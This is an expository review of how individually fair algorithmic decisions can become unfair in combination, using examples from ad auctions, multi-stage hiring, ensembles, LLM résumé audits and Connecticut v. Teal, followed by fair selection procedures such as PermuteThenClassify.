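When someone needs several approvals, individually fair decisions can become unfair in combination if the approval probabilities are high. In an example from Mossé, two identical classifiers independently approve one person with probability 1 and another with probability 1/2, and the metric permits a gap of 1/2. The chances of getting both approvals are 1 and 1/4, so the gap grows to 3/4. This mirrors the case where one approval is enough, because a person fails to get both approvals if she receives at least one rejection.

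Low probabilities shrink the gap instead, but the worse-off person's relative disadvantage may still grow. If two committees each independently approve one applicant with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2, the applicants' chances of getting both approvals are 0.09 and 0.04. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but the ratio of their chances rises from 1.5 to 2.25. For this reason, Mossé argues for measuring ratios instead of differences.

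The two approvals often use different metrics as well. Dwork and Ilvento describe a university that admits ten students with identical academic records. Two can pay the tuition from family money or private scholarships, five need help with a quarter of it, and three need help with all of it. The financial aid office cannot afford to help everyone, so it offers each student a full package with the same probability. If that probability is one half, the two students with funding can attend regardless, and the other eight have a 50% chance of being able to attend.

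Both offices treated all ten students identically. Whether the result is fair depends on the metric for attending the university, which neither office was responsible for choosing. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that this metric should probably follow academic qualification, and by that standard the ten students should have equal chances. They note that the right metric for buying a home may differ from both the lender's metric and the metric for finding a willing seller.

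They prove that failures are possible whenever two people differ under both input metrics and the output metric places them no further apart than either input metric does. Setting the output distance to the larger of the two input distances does not always prevent these failures. In Mossé's example, both input distances are 1/2 but the final gap is 3/4.

A full test of college access has to combine the AND and OR rules. Suppose two equally qualified students each have a 0.3 chance of admission at each of five colleges. One can pay, and the other depends on aid that each college grants half the time, independently of its admission decision. The first student has a 0.83 chance of being able to attend at least one college. The second has a 0.15 chance of admission with aid at each college, which gives a 0.56 chance of being able to attend at least one.

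### Order of arrival

An employer has five equally qualified candidates for one job, interviews them one at a time and hires the first to pass. Each has a 50% chance of passing if interviewed, so the interview is fair on its own. But each candidate gets an interview only if everyone before them fails, so their chances of getting the job are 50%, 25%, 12.5%, about 6% and 3%.

If the employer put the candidates in random order, each would have about a 19% chance. An auditor therefore needs to know how the order is set as well as how the interviewer decides. Dwork and Ilvento calculate a person's probability over the randomness in who turns up, in what order, and how the classifier decides. A test that fixes the order in advance cannot assess fairness in this sense, because that order may place one person ahead of another.

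Applications can be reviewed in an unfair order without bad intent. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a bank that uses a fair classifier to sort loan applicants into categories of credit risk and shows its loan officers only the category. The bank's software lists applications by surname by default. If the bank has money for only a few loans, the officers are likely to grant them to Adams and Alvarez before they reach Zhang and Zou, even though they never see a name.

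Even when employers choose more carefully, a candidate's chances depend on the interview order. Arsenis and Kleinberg (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities*, study an employer who must accept or reject each candidate immediately after the interview. The employer gets the best hire on average by starting with a high standard and lowering it as fewer candidates remain. Weak candidates therefore have a chance only if they come later, while strong candidates do better early, before someone else takes the job. With a constant standard, weak candidates no longer gain from coming later, but strong candidates still do better early.

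Arsenis and Kleinberg define time-independent fairness as the requirement that a candidate of a given quality have the same chance of being hired in every possible order of arrival. An employer who knows how quality is distributed can meet this requirement and still expect a hire at least half as good as the best candidate, which is the best general guarantee even without the requirement. But an employer who has to fill the post cannot meet the requirement and also guarantee any positive fraction of the best candidate's expected quality.

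Dwork and Ilvento prove a stricter limit for an employer that must choose exactly $n$ people as they arrive, without knowing how many will come. If an adversary can set the order of arrival, no fair procedure exists. The employer must accept all of the first $n$ people in case no one else comes, so the next person to arrive has no chance, however similar she is to those accepted.

With language models, order can matter even when no post has been filled. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models on pairs of résumés, and all four chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models chose it less than half the time. This problem is in the component itself, and an auditor can find it by swapping the two résumés and rerunning the comparison.

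### Whether the failures are contrived

The theorems on competition, OR and AND show only that some combinations of fair classifiers are unfair. A sceptic could argue that the proofs use unusual probabilities and that combinations of ordinary classifiers would rarely be unfair.

Dwork and Ilvento tested the competition case in a small simulation relevant to this objection. They generated groups of 100 imaginary students, each with a random score for a seminar and another, unrelated score for a free pizza lunch at the same hour. The difference between two students' scores for an event limited how much their chances of being invited to it could differ. For each event, Dwork and Ilvento used linear programming to find a fair classifier that favoured the students with the highest scores, with at most 30 seminar invitations and 40 pizza invitations on average. They did not design the classifiers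 to clash. Each student could then receive only one invitation.

| If a student qualifies for both | Pizza: pairs treated unfairly | Pizza: largest excess | Seminar: pairs treated unfairly | Seminar: largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar always wins | 23% | 0.35 | None | None |
| Pizza always wins | None | None | 20% | 0.39 |
| Coin flip | 21% | 0.17 | 14% | 0.19 |
| Pizza wins with probability equal to the pizza score | 42% | 0.12 | 21% | 0.41 |
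| Pizza wins with probability equal to the seminar score | 25% | 0.28 | 16% | 0.23 |

The excess is how far a gap exceeds its permitted size. The table gives the largest excess in each group, averaged over at least 100 groups. The coin flip made the worst violations smaller but spread them over both events. When students with high pizza scores also tended to choose pizza, as seems natural, 42% of pairs had too large a gap in their chances of a pizza invitation.

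This shows that failures do not require specially chosen classifiers, at least under competition, but it does not show how often real systems fail. The students were imaginary, and their two scores were independent. The setup also favored classifiers that used as much of the permitted gap as possible, which left little room for competition to add to it. A classifier that used less of the gap would leave more room. Field studies of online job ads provide some evidence from real platforms, though they compare groups rather than individuals.

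The average excess was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the rule and the event, which was much smaller than the largest. Even so, Dwork and Ilvento doubt that a certifier could allow for it with a small tolerance like delta in DP, because in most of the arrangements they tried, the worst-treated pair exceeded its limit by more than 0.2 for at least one event.

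## Testing group fairness across stages and competing systems

Group fairness needs no similarity metric, but it too can fail when decisions are combined. A group's overall success rate depends on which members succeed at each decision, and this cannot be determined from the rates for the individual decisions. Two groups can therefore have equal rates in every decision and unequal rates overall.

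### Two applications instead of one

Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which everyone has the same official level of qualification, but that level covers a range of ability. In group A, a college accepts half the applicants with certainty and the other half with probability 0.5. In group B, it accepts everyone with probability 0.75. The average is 0.75 in both groups, so the college satisfies conditional parity. Now suppose that everyone applies to two such colleges, which decide independently. The average chances of at least one offer are

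$$\text{A: } \tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times(1-0.5^2)=0.875,\qquad \text{B: } 1-0.25^2=0.9375 .$$

Half of group A gains nothing from the second application, because those applicants were already certain of a place, while everyone in group B gains. The combination fails the group test, but it is still individually fair if the colleges were, because the gap between any two applicants' chances of a place has not grown.

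If two independent decisions accept a person with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, a group's average chance of at least one acceptance is the average of $p$, plus the average of $p'$, minus the average of $pp'$. Parity in each decision makes the first two terms equal across groups, so the combined rates are equal only if the average of $pp'$ is equal too. This requires $p$ and $p'$ to have the same covariance in both groups. In the example, the covariance is 0.0625 in group A and zero in group B, which accounts for the gap between their combined rates of 0.875 and 0.9375. If applicants needed both acceptances, the gap would be the same size, but group A would have the higher rate, at 0.625 compared with 0.5625.

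An auditor cannot calculate this covariance from each college's acceptance rates alone, and needs records that link the same person's results across colleges. The colleges could avoid the problem by giving everyone with the same official qualification the same chance, since Dwork and Ilvento prove that parity then still holds. But they would have to ignore real differences between applicants in group A.

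### Two stages of hiring

The problem can be worse when people must pass one stage to reach the next. Suppose an employer uses a written test and then an interview, and an auditor tries each stage separately on 100 qualified people from each of two groups. Each stage passes 50 people in both groups. In the first group, the same 50 pass both stages. In the second group, passing one stage has no bearing on passing the other, so only about 25 pass both.

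| Qualified people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Pass the interview, if everyone has one | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Pass the interview, among those who passed the test | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Get the job | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The separate audits cover only the first two rows. The relevant row for the second stage is the third, because in practice only people who pass the test get an interview.

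Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out when certificates for two stages can be combined. They start from equal opportunity, the requirement that qualified people in different groups succeed at the same rate, and allow a multiplier in favour of the minority group. Their result needs two conditions:

1. Among people qualified for the job, the minority group passes the first stage at $1+\varepsilon$ times the majority's rate or more.
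2. Among qualified people who passed the first stage, the minority group passes the second at $1+\delta$ times the majority's rate or more.

Qualified minority applicants then get the job at a rate at least $(1+\varepsilon)(1+\delta)$ times the majority's. (Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are not the privacy parameters.) The proof multiplies the chance of passing the first stage by the chance of passing the second after passing the first. In the table, the second group's relative rate is 1 at the test and one half at the interview, so its overall relative rate is one half.

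The rule also shows how stages can offset each other. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview, and the employer then treats all interviewees alike, the expected number of minority hires is 0.5. It is the same if the threefold preference applies at the hiring stage instead. If minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview but, once interviewed, only a third as likely to be hired, the number falls to 0.2, which matches their 10% share of the applicants. However, a later stage has limited power to correct an earlier one, because the employer can hire only people who were interviewed.

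The first condition is harder to meet than it looks because it judges the first stage by qualification for the job, while whoever screens résumés may judge people by the résumé. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who has the skills but was never taught how to write a good résumé. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but only 90 in one group and 60 in the other have résumés that meet the screener's standard. If the screener invites everyone who meets that standard, it treats the two groups equally by its own definition of "qualified". If the employer then hires half of those invited from each group, it hires 45 from one and 30 from the other. An auditor should therefore check how each stage's certificate defines "qualified".

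The same difficulty arises in recommender systems, where one model retrieves a shortlist of items and another ranks it. *From Models to Systems* (2024) notes that the pipeline results apply directly when an item is either relevant or not, but that the retrieval stage is more complicated to evaluate when items can be good in several respects.

### Parity for women that misses new mothers

Competition for an advertising slot can break group parity as well as individual fairness. If household advertisers outbid an employer more often for women than for men, a test of conditional parity will detect the resulting gap. However, the employer's attempt to correct the gap may hide a different problem.

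Dwork and Ilvento describe household advertisers who bid especially high for new mothers. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, that 25 of the women are new mothers, and that the household advertisers always outbid the employer for them. If the employer bids equally for men and women, its job ad reaches 60% of everyone else. The employer sees that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for them, but not by enough to win any of the new mothers.

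| People who see the job ad | Men | New mothers | Other women | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bids | 60 of 100 | 0 of 25 | 45 of 75 | 45 of 100 |
| Higher bids for women | 60 of 100 | 0 of 25 | 60 of 75 | 60 of 100 |

The second row satisfies parity between men and women, but new mothers still never see the ad. All the extra ads went to other women, who now see the ad more often than men do. Fathers of young children may be unaffected.

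The employer could solve this by testing more subgroups if it knew who the new mothers were. But Dwork and Ilvento point out that employers are unlikely to have data on parental status and may be legally barred from collecting it, while an advertiser of household goods is free to use it. So a different company has the data needed to test the job ad.

Parity can also hold while a subgroup is treated worse. In another of their examples, a hospital advertises cancer screening to older adults and a grocery service advertises mainly to women. Both check that they treat racial groups equally. Suppose the hospital bids for everyone over 50, the grocery service bids for 80% of women and 20% of men, and the grocery ad wins every tie. The screening ad then reaches 20% of older women and 80% of older men. If each racial group has equal numbers of older men and women, the ad reaches 50% of older people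 in every group, so both advertisers pass the test. Dwork and Ilvento prove that parity always holds when the two tasks are unrelated in this sense, the tie-breaking rule is the same for everyone, and each advertiser treats equally qualified people alike. In such cases, passing the test is no evidence that subgroups are treated equally.

### Evidence from job advertising

Lambrecht and Tucker (*Algorithmic Bias?*, 2019) ran a Facebook ad for information about careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They targeted all adults and set the same maximum bid for men and women. Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million to women. Among people aged 25 to 34, Facebook showed it 663,000 times to men and 496,000 to women.

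They then looked for the cause. Women clicked on 0.167% of the ads they saw and men on 0.131%, so a lack of interest among women did not explain the gap. Women were also more active on Facebook than men, and the gap in the number of people reached was not related to a country's wealth or to measures of women's education and employment. But women cost more to reach. Facebook's suggested bid per click was about 5 cents higher for women, compared with an average of 45 cents, and the premium was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. One possible reason, based on data from a separate online retailer, is that women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket.

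Competition between individually neutral advertisers would produce this pattern. Smaller tests on Google, Instagram and Twitter also showed the ad to more men. On Instagram, men also clicked more often, so the cause there is less clear. Lambrecht and Tucker tested essentially one ad and could not see the auctions, so they call their evidence about other advertisers' bids suggestive rather than conclusive.

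They also tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, so that they could spend more on reaching women. Facebook rejected the ads because its rules did not allow a job ad to exclude either sex. The rule was meant to keep each ad fair, but it prevented them from correcting the overall imbalance this way.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the role of competition more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran the same ad for the same audience at daily budgets from \$1 to \$50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. Since only the budget differed, the shift must come from which auctions the ad could win at each budget.

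A second set of experiments found a different cause. Ali and colleagues ran ads for 11 kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that every ad faced the same competition. The lumber ads still reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. (Facebook does not report race, so they built the target audience from North Carolina voter records so that a user's region indicated race.) To test whether users' reactions were responsible, they made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the "male" squares reached an audience that was about 58% men, and the "female" squares one that was about 44% men. Facebook's software was apparently classifying the pictures and predicting who would find them relevant.

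The skew from pictures arises within one part of the system, the platform's relevance model, so Facebook could find it by testing that model alone. The skew from budgets depends on other advertisers' bids, so no test of a single advertiser would reveal it. The employer, however, sees the same thing in both cases, an unbalanced audience despite neutral targeting. Neither study measured whether users were qualified for the jobs, so both are evidence about equal rates overall rather than among equally qualified people. Ali and colleagues also warn that their figures describe their own ads, not job ads in general.

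Testing the whole system still requires choosing what to count. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) criticises the settlement for counting how often an ad appears instead of how many people see it. Lambrecht and Tucker found that women who saw their ad tended to see it more times than men did, so counting appearances understated the gap between the numbers of men and women reached. The evaluation also found that Meta's system reduces disparities but raises the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reaches fewer people. The settlement allows Meta to equalise access in this way.

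### Fair models inside an unfair ensemble

Many prediction systems combine the outputs of several models into one decision. The covariance problem affects these ensembles too. Suppose three models each approve 30% of the qualified people in each of two groups, and the majority decides. If the models always agree about the first group, the ensemble approves 30% of its qualified members. If they make independent decisions about the second group, the ensemble approves only about 22% of its qualified members.

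*Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) examined 168 ensembles from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models and compete. One ensemble assessed credit risk by averaging the predicted probabilities of nine models. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 20.3 percentage points. Removing two of the models cut the difference to 14.8 points, even though both were fair when tested alone, so testing each model separately would have given no reason to remove them.

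The rule for combining models can affect fairness as much as the choice of models. An ensemble that predicted income had a gap of 14 points between men and women when it averaged the probabilities of its four models, but only 7 points when each model had one vote. One of the four was a decision tree that always gave a probability of 0 or 1, while the others gave intermediate values. The tree therefore dominated the average and changed 558 of 9,049 predictions. It was also less fair than the other models, so averaging amplified a bias already present in one model. Averaging was fairer in another ensemble, so neither rule is fairer in general.

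The credit example is closer to a pure failure of composition, but it is weaker evidence because its dataset has only 1,000 people. Gohar and colleagues found that fairness scores on small datasets vary considerably with how people are randomly split between training and testing, so they averaged ten runs to reduce the variation. They also found that software libraries offered no way to measure the fairness of the models inside an ensemble or of their combinations.

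### Audits of language models in hiring

Employers now use AI at every step from writing job descriptions to predicting who will leave, but Sharma and Molamohammadi note that researchers have mostly studied résumé screening. Recent audits reflect this focus. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, one Black and one white, for 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with a commercial hiring model on real résumés, after software has masked personal details.

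Designs like these are good at finding bias within one part of a system. Because matched candidates are otherwise comparable, an auditor can attribute a consistent difference in their scores to race. But the scores alone don't determine who is hired. If the model slightly favours one group, later interviews may cancel the difference or enlarge it, and even if the model scores both groups equally, they may fare differently in the interviews.

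Even for single components, the evidence is mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* reviews several audits that changed only the names on résumés and found racial and gender disparities. In India, one study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another, which changed names in interview transcripts, found no significant effect. It also cites an audit in which ties and a preference for one position in the order had effects as large as the demographic ones. An auditor who combined measurements from several stages would have to account for this noise throughout the calculation.

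*Bias in the Tails* (2026) comes closer to studying composition. It looks for bias in the résumé summaries that a language model writes partway through the hiring process, which a recruiter or another model may read instead of the résumé. It cites research showing that small disparities can compound when one model relies on another's output, and argues that audits of average results can miss harm in rare, extreme cases. A biased summary shows where a disparity could enter, but to learn how much of it carries through to the final decision, an auditor would have to follow the same applicants from the summary onward and record who drops out at each stage.

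### When a fair result does not excuse an unfair stage

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that only the final result of an employer's selection process should count when its parts can offset each other. The state of Connecticut required employees seeking permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test. It then chose among those who passed, using past performance, recommendations and seniority, and took steps to ensure that it promoted a significant number of minority candidates.

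| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.17%) | 206 of 259 (79.54%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.5 |
| Promoted, among all candidates | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.7 |

The relative rates multiply as they do in *Fair Pipelines*, although these figures cover all candidates, not just qualified ones. The second stage more than offset the disparity in the first. Federal guidelines generally treated a relative rate below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the test failed that standard but the whole process passed it.

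Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. By five votes to four, the Court held that the state's favourable "bottom line" was no defence. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects "any individual" from being deprived of employment opportunities because of race, and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded. The Court compared the case to an earlier one, in which a company's refusal to hire mothers of preschool children violated Title VII even though 75% to 80% of the people in the job were women. Similarly, a job ad can reach enough women overall but no new mothers.

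Under the ruling, the state could still defend an unequal test by showing that it measured skills the job required. For a certifier, the decision means that each stage at which people can be eliminated must be examined, even when the final result is fair. The final result must also be tested because, as the hiring example shows, it can be unfair even when every stage is fair. A certificate must therefore include the pass rates at every stage, among the people who reached it, as well as the final rates.

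The four dissenting judges thought the whole process was the right thing to measure, since the plaintiffs had themselves relied on group statistics to prove discrimination. They also thought an employer could get around the ruling by making the test score one factor in a single decision instead of a separate hurdle. There would then be no pass rate to challenge, and the employer could promote far fewer Black candidates than Connecticut had and still avoid liability for disparate impact. A certifier who tests stage by stage should therefore check how the employer has drawn the boundaries between stages, because merging two stages can remove a disparity from the records without helping anyone it affects.

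## Building a fair system from fair parts

Designers can prevent some of these failures by changing how the parts fit together, without rewriting the parts. The simplest repair is to remove the conflict. For the school whose free breakfast clashes with an exam class, Dwork and Ilvento suggest bagged breakfasts that students can take to the class. If the conflict can't be removed, several procedures keep the combined system individually fair. All rest on assumptions, and most lead to fewer positive decisions or a less selective choice.

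### Several tasks and one slot

RandomizeThenClassify works for tasks that compete for one slot. The platform draws one task at random, with the same odds for every user, then runs only that task's fair classifier. If this classifier rejects the user, the slot stays empty, even if another advertiser would have wanted it.

Suppose the platform draws a task with probability $w$, and the task's classifier accepts two users with probabilities $p_u$ and $p_v$. Their final chances differ by $w|p_u-p_v|$, which is at most the gap when the classifier runs alone. The platform doesn't need access to anyone's metric, and the advertisers don't need to coordinate.

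With an even draw, Ruth and Carla, the two equally suited job candidates, each see the job ad with probability 0.4, but their chances of seeing any ad fall from 0.92 and 0.82 to 0.70 and 0.45. Advertisers can partly offset this drop by bidding more often, but even if the job advertiser always bid, it would reach each woman only half the time.

A shared "fairness budget", modelled on the privacy budget, would be more restrictive. Dwork and Ilvento point out that it would have to use the smaller of the two distances between any pair of people. Ruth and Carla are at distance zero as job candidates, so the household advertiser would have to bid for them equally, even though they differ as shoppers.

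Another repair changes only the advertiser that loses the ties. If the household ad wins every tie, the slot is still free for the job ad 40% of the time for Ruth and 90% of the time for Carla. The job advertiser can even this out by considering Carla only 4/9 of the time when her slot is free. In general, if $q$ is the probability that a user's slot is free and $q_{\min}$ is the lowest such probability among all users, the advertiser considers each user with probability $q_{\min}/q$ when that user's slot is free.

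| Rule | Job ad: Ruth, Carla | Household ad: Ruth, Carla | Any ad: Ruth, Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household ad wins ties | 0.32, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.92, 0.82 |
| RandomizeThenClassify, even draw | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.45 |
| Job advertiser thins its bids | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.92, 0.42 |

Thinning doesn't affect the household advertiser and fills more slots than the random draw, but it achieves equality only by showing Carla fewer job ads. The reduction grows as competition increases. If household ads claim one user's slot 99% of the time, the job advertiser can show its ad to equally qualified users less than 1% of the time. The job advertiser also has to know how often competitors claim each user's slot, which they may not want to reveal and which may be private information.

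Thinning can also mislead an auditor. The job advertiser looks unfair when tested alone, because it bids for Ruth with probability 0.80 and for Carla with probability 0.36. It would actually be unfair if the household advertiser left the market.

### A fixed number of places

An employer filling one post could run a fair classifier on every candidate and repeat the process until exactly one passes. Dwork and colleagues warn that conditioning on this outcome can be very unfair. Suppose the classifier accepts two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and the fairness metric allows these probabilities to differ by at most 0.4. When exactly one of the two passes, it is the first candidate nine times out of ten. Their chances of getting the post are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8.

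PermuteThenClassify avoids this. The employer puts the candidates in random order and runs the classifier on one at a time until the places are full. If the number of candidates left falls to the number of places left, the employer accepts them all. In the example, the stronger candidate gets the post with probability 0.9 when she comes first and 0.5 when she comes second, so her overall chance is 0.7 and her rival's is 0.3, a gap of exactly 0.4.

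The proof pairs each order with the one in which two candidates, $u$ and $v$, trade positions. Dwork and Ilvento show that $u$'s chance in one order and $v$'s chance in the other differ by at most $|p_u-p_v|$. Since all orders are equally likely, their overall chances also differ by at most that much. The procedure works with any fair classifier, but it makes little use of the judgement of one that is too strict. If there are 100 applicants for ten places and the classifier accepts only two people on average, about eight places go to whoever happens to be at the end of the list.

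Dwork and Ilvento proposed WeightedSampling to address this weakness. It gives every group of the required size a weight equal to the sum of its members' acceptance probabilities, then draws one group in proportion to the weights. Replacing $u$ with $v$ changes a group's weight only by the difference between their acceptance probabilities, so similar people have similar chances of being selected. The proof requires the classifier to accept at least one person on average.

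Dwork and Ilvento expected WeightedSampling to choose better groups than PermuteThenClassify in most cases, but its choices can be close to random. It is equivalent to filling one place in proportion to the applicants' acceptance probabilities and the rest at random. With ten places and 100 applicants whose probabilities add up to ten, someone the classifier would certainly accept has an 18% chance of a place, compared with 9% for someone it would certainly reject. The employer can use this equivalent method to avoid listing all 17 trillion possible groups.

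### Selection that is useful as well as fair

A pure lottery is always fair, so fairness alone is a low standard for a selection procedure. Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2022), in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, looked for the fair procedure that selects the best people. They treat each person's acceptance probability as a score and measure a group's value by its total score. Their procedure has two steps:

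1. Add the same amount to every score, or subtract it, until the scores add up to the number of places. Cap the results at 0 and 1.
2. Treat the results as selection probabilities and settle them two people at a time. Each random step moves probability from one person to the other, without changing the total or either person's average, until exactly the right number of people have a 1.

A uniform shift leaves the gaps between people unchanged, and the caps can only narrow them. The designer therefore needs the scores but not the metric behind them. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no procedure achieves a higher expected total while keeping the gap between any two people within the gap between their scores.

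They compare it with the older procedures in a case with two places and three candidates, who have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1:

| Procedure | Chance of each weaker candidate | Chance of the strongest | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| WeightedSampling | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| Shift and settle | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

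Fairness still lowers the expected total score of those selected. In another of their examples, two places go to four candidates with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the best fair selection has an expected total of 1.3175. If the weakest candidate improves to 0.3, that total falls to 1.2975. The better she is, the closer her chances must be to those of the strongest candidates, which reduces their chances.

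The score may also be a poor guide to a person's real value. For this case, Bairaktari and colleagues maximise the smallest ratio of any person's chance of selection to their score. When the scores add up to more than the number of places, the best method is to scale them all down by the same factor and use the results as the chances of selection, so that nobody's chance drops to zero because their score is low.

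### Candidates who arrive one at a time

All these procedures assume that the employer can see the whole list before choosing. If it must decide on each person as they arrive, the result depends on what it knows about arrivals. When people come in random order and their number is known, PermuteThenClassify works without the shuffle. When an adversary sets the order but the number is known, the employer can be fair by choosing in advance, by lottery, which positions in the queue to accept, but this ignores merit.

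When the number of people in the queue is also unknown, no fair procedure exists. The employer cannot tell whether the queue is about to end, so it must accept the first people to arrive. Dwork and Ilvento considered requiring the employer to fill its places with high probability rather than with certainty, but they report that this fails when the queue could have many different lengths.

Letting candidates wait avoids the problem. Bairaktari and colleagues allow the employer to reject people immediately but to accept nobody until the end. The employer groups candidates with nearly equal scores into bands, keeps a random sample from each band on hold, and chooses from those who remain at the end. With ten places and a fairness tolerance of 0.01, about 120 people have to wait, compared with up to 1,000 under a simpler version. The guarantee on quality is weak at this setting, because the expected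 total score could be as much as 2.1 below the best possible, and ten people can score at most 10.

### Quotas

Some selections have to meet a quota. A college may need enough students who can pay full tuition, or a law may reserve a share of places for one group. Dwork and Ilvento show that such a quota can make individual fairness impossible.

Suppose there are 20 places and at least half must go to group A, which has ten members. Group B has 50 members, and each person in A has five exact equals in B. The college must admit everyone in A, which leaves ten places for B, so at least one person in B has a chance of at most 1/5. That person's equal in A is certain to be admitted. The two are at distance zero, but their chances differ by at least 4/5, whatever procedure the college uses.

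The same reasoning gives a limit on quotas when the groups are not so closely matched. If everyone in A has the same number of counterparts in B, the average selection rates of the two groups cannot differ by more than the average distance between counterparts. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, a university has 550 places, 100 applicants who can pay and 1,000 who cannot. Each applicant who can pay has ten counterparts among the others, one at distance 0, five at 0.1 and four at 0.25, for an average of 0.15. The university can therefore reserve at most 63 places for those who can pay. If it needs more, it can run PermuteThenClassify separately in each group, which treats similar people alike within a group but not across groups.

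### Selecting people whom someone else will score

Selection often precedes another decision about the same people, such as a bonus or a promotion. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* examines a selection stage followed by a scoring stage that compares people only with their teammates. Each stage is fair by itself, because similar people have similar chances of selection and similar members of the same team get similar scores.

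However, a person's score can depend heavily on their team. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Frank both have a qualification of 0.8, but Alice joins a strong team and Frank a weak one. If each team divides a bonus pool of 100 according to merit, Alice gets 35 and Frank gets 57. If every member of a team gets the same bonus, set by the team's average quality, Alice gets 60 and Frank gets 40.

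A well-meant hiring policy can therefore backfire. A company might place its talented minority hires together for mutual support, or spread them among weaker teams so that they stand out. The first policy lowers their bonuses if each team divides a fixed pool, and the second does so if team members share bonuses equally. The bonus policy may also change after hiring, so Dwork and colleagues ask for a robust selection stage, one that gives fair final results with every scoring rule in a stated class.

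They describe the class by a single function instead of a list of rules. For person $u$ in team $C$ and person $v$ in team $C'$, it gives the largest difference in score that any permitted rule $f$ could produce:

$$\delta\big((C,u),(C',v)\big)=\sup_{f}\,|f(C,u)-f(C',v)| .$$

An overestimate is safe, though it makes selection harder. For each pair of people, the designer sorts the possible teams into clusters. Within each cluster, every permitted rule must score the two people similarly. The selection stage must then give the two people similar chances of being placed in each cluster. Dwork and colleagues prove that this keeps the gap in final results within a constant multiple of the distance between the two people.

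One useful class of rules gives similar scores to similar people when one replaces the other on a team. For these rules, it is enough for selection to be monotonic, meaning that if $v$ is more likely than $u$ to be chosen overall, then $v$ is at least as likely as $u$ to join any given set of teammates. PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling are both monotonic. If average scores lie between 0 and 1, with zero for people who are not selected, then the average scores of two people at distance $d$ differ by at most $2d$. At most $d$ comes from the difference in their chances of selection, and at most another $d$ from the difference in their scores in matching teams.

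Bairaktari and colleagues' procedure is not always monotonic, because it controls each person's chance of selection but not who is selected with whom. With four equal candidates and two places, if the procedure settles the probabilities in list order, the first two candidates are never selected together. Shuffling the list first solves the problem in this case.

Counting unselected people as zero can hide unfairness among those who are hired. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart under the metric and each has a 10% chance of being hired, but never onto the same team. If the company always promotes one of them once hired and never promotes the other, their overall chances of promotion are 10% and 0%. The metric permits that gap, even though the job offers would look very different to the two new employees.

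For this stricter standard, Dwork and colleagues designed the Conditioning Mechanism. It accepts each person independently with a fair probability, draws the team at random from those accepted, and starts again if too few were accepted. The probabilities must add up to at least one and a half times the team size. For teams of 12 or more, any two people's probabilities must also differ by no more than five eighths of the permitted distance, and the mechanism then needs at most 1.6 rounds on average. However, the difference between two people's chances of landing in each cluster is only proven to be at most 12 times their distance, so a certifier learns nothing from this bound about people more than one twelfth apart.

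Another construction lets a company plan the mix of its teams when a team's score depends only on how many people it has at each quality level. The company first decides how many people to select from each level, then uses any fair selection method within the level. The levels must be clearly separated, and their selection rates may differ by only a limited fraction of the distance between them, for the same reason that quotas can fail.

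Under some scoring rules, no selection procedure can make the whole system fair. Suppose teams of two are chosen from three identical people, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Fair selection must make all three teams equally likely. If a rule gives both members 0 in team $ab$, 1 in team $ac$ and 0.5 in team $bc$, the average scores are 1/3 for $a$, 1/6 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$. The guarantees also assume that both stages use the same metric, and that nobody changes the scoring rule after seeing who is on the team, for instance to deny a particular employee a large bonus.

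### What the designer has to give up

An organisation that controls every stage can design them together. In simulations of two rounds of selection on real data, *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) achieved much lower unfairness with a negligible loss of precision. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) adds a penalty for unfairness to the selector's objective, based on either a weighted sum of two group measures or the worse of the two. A certifier would still have to measure the result, because a penalty only discourages violations.

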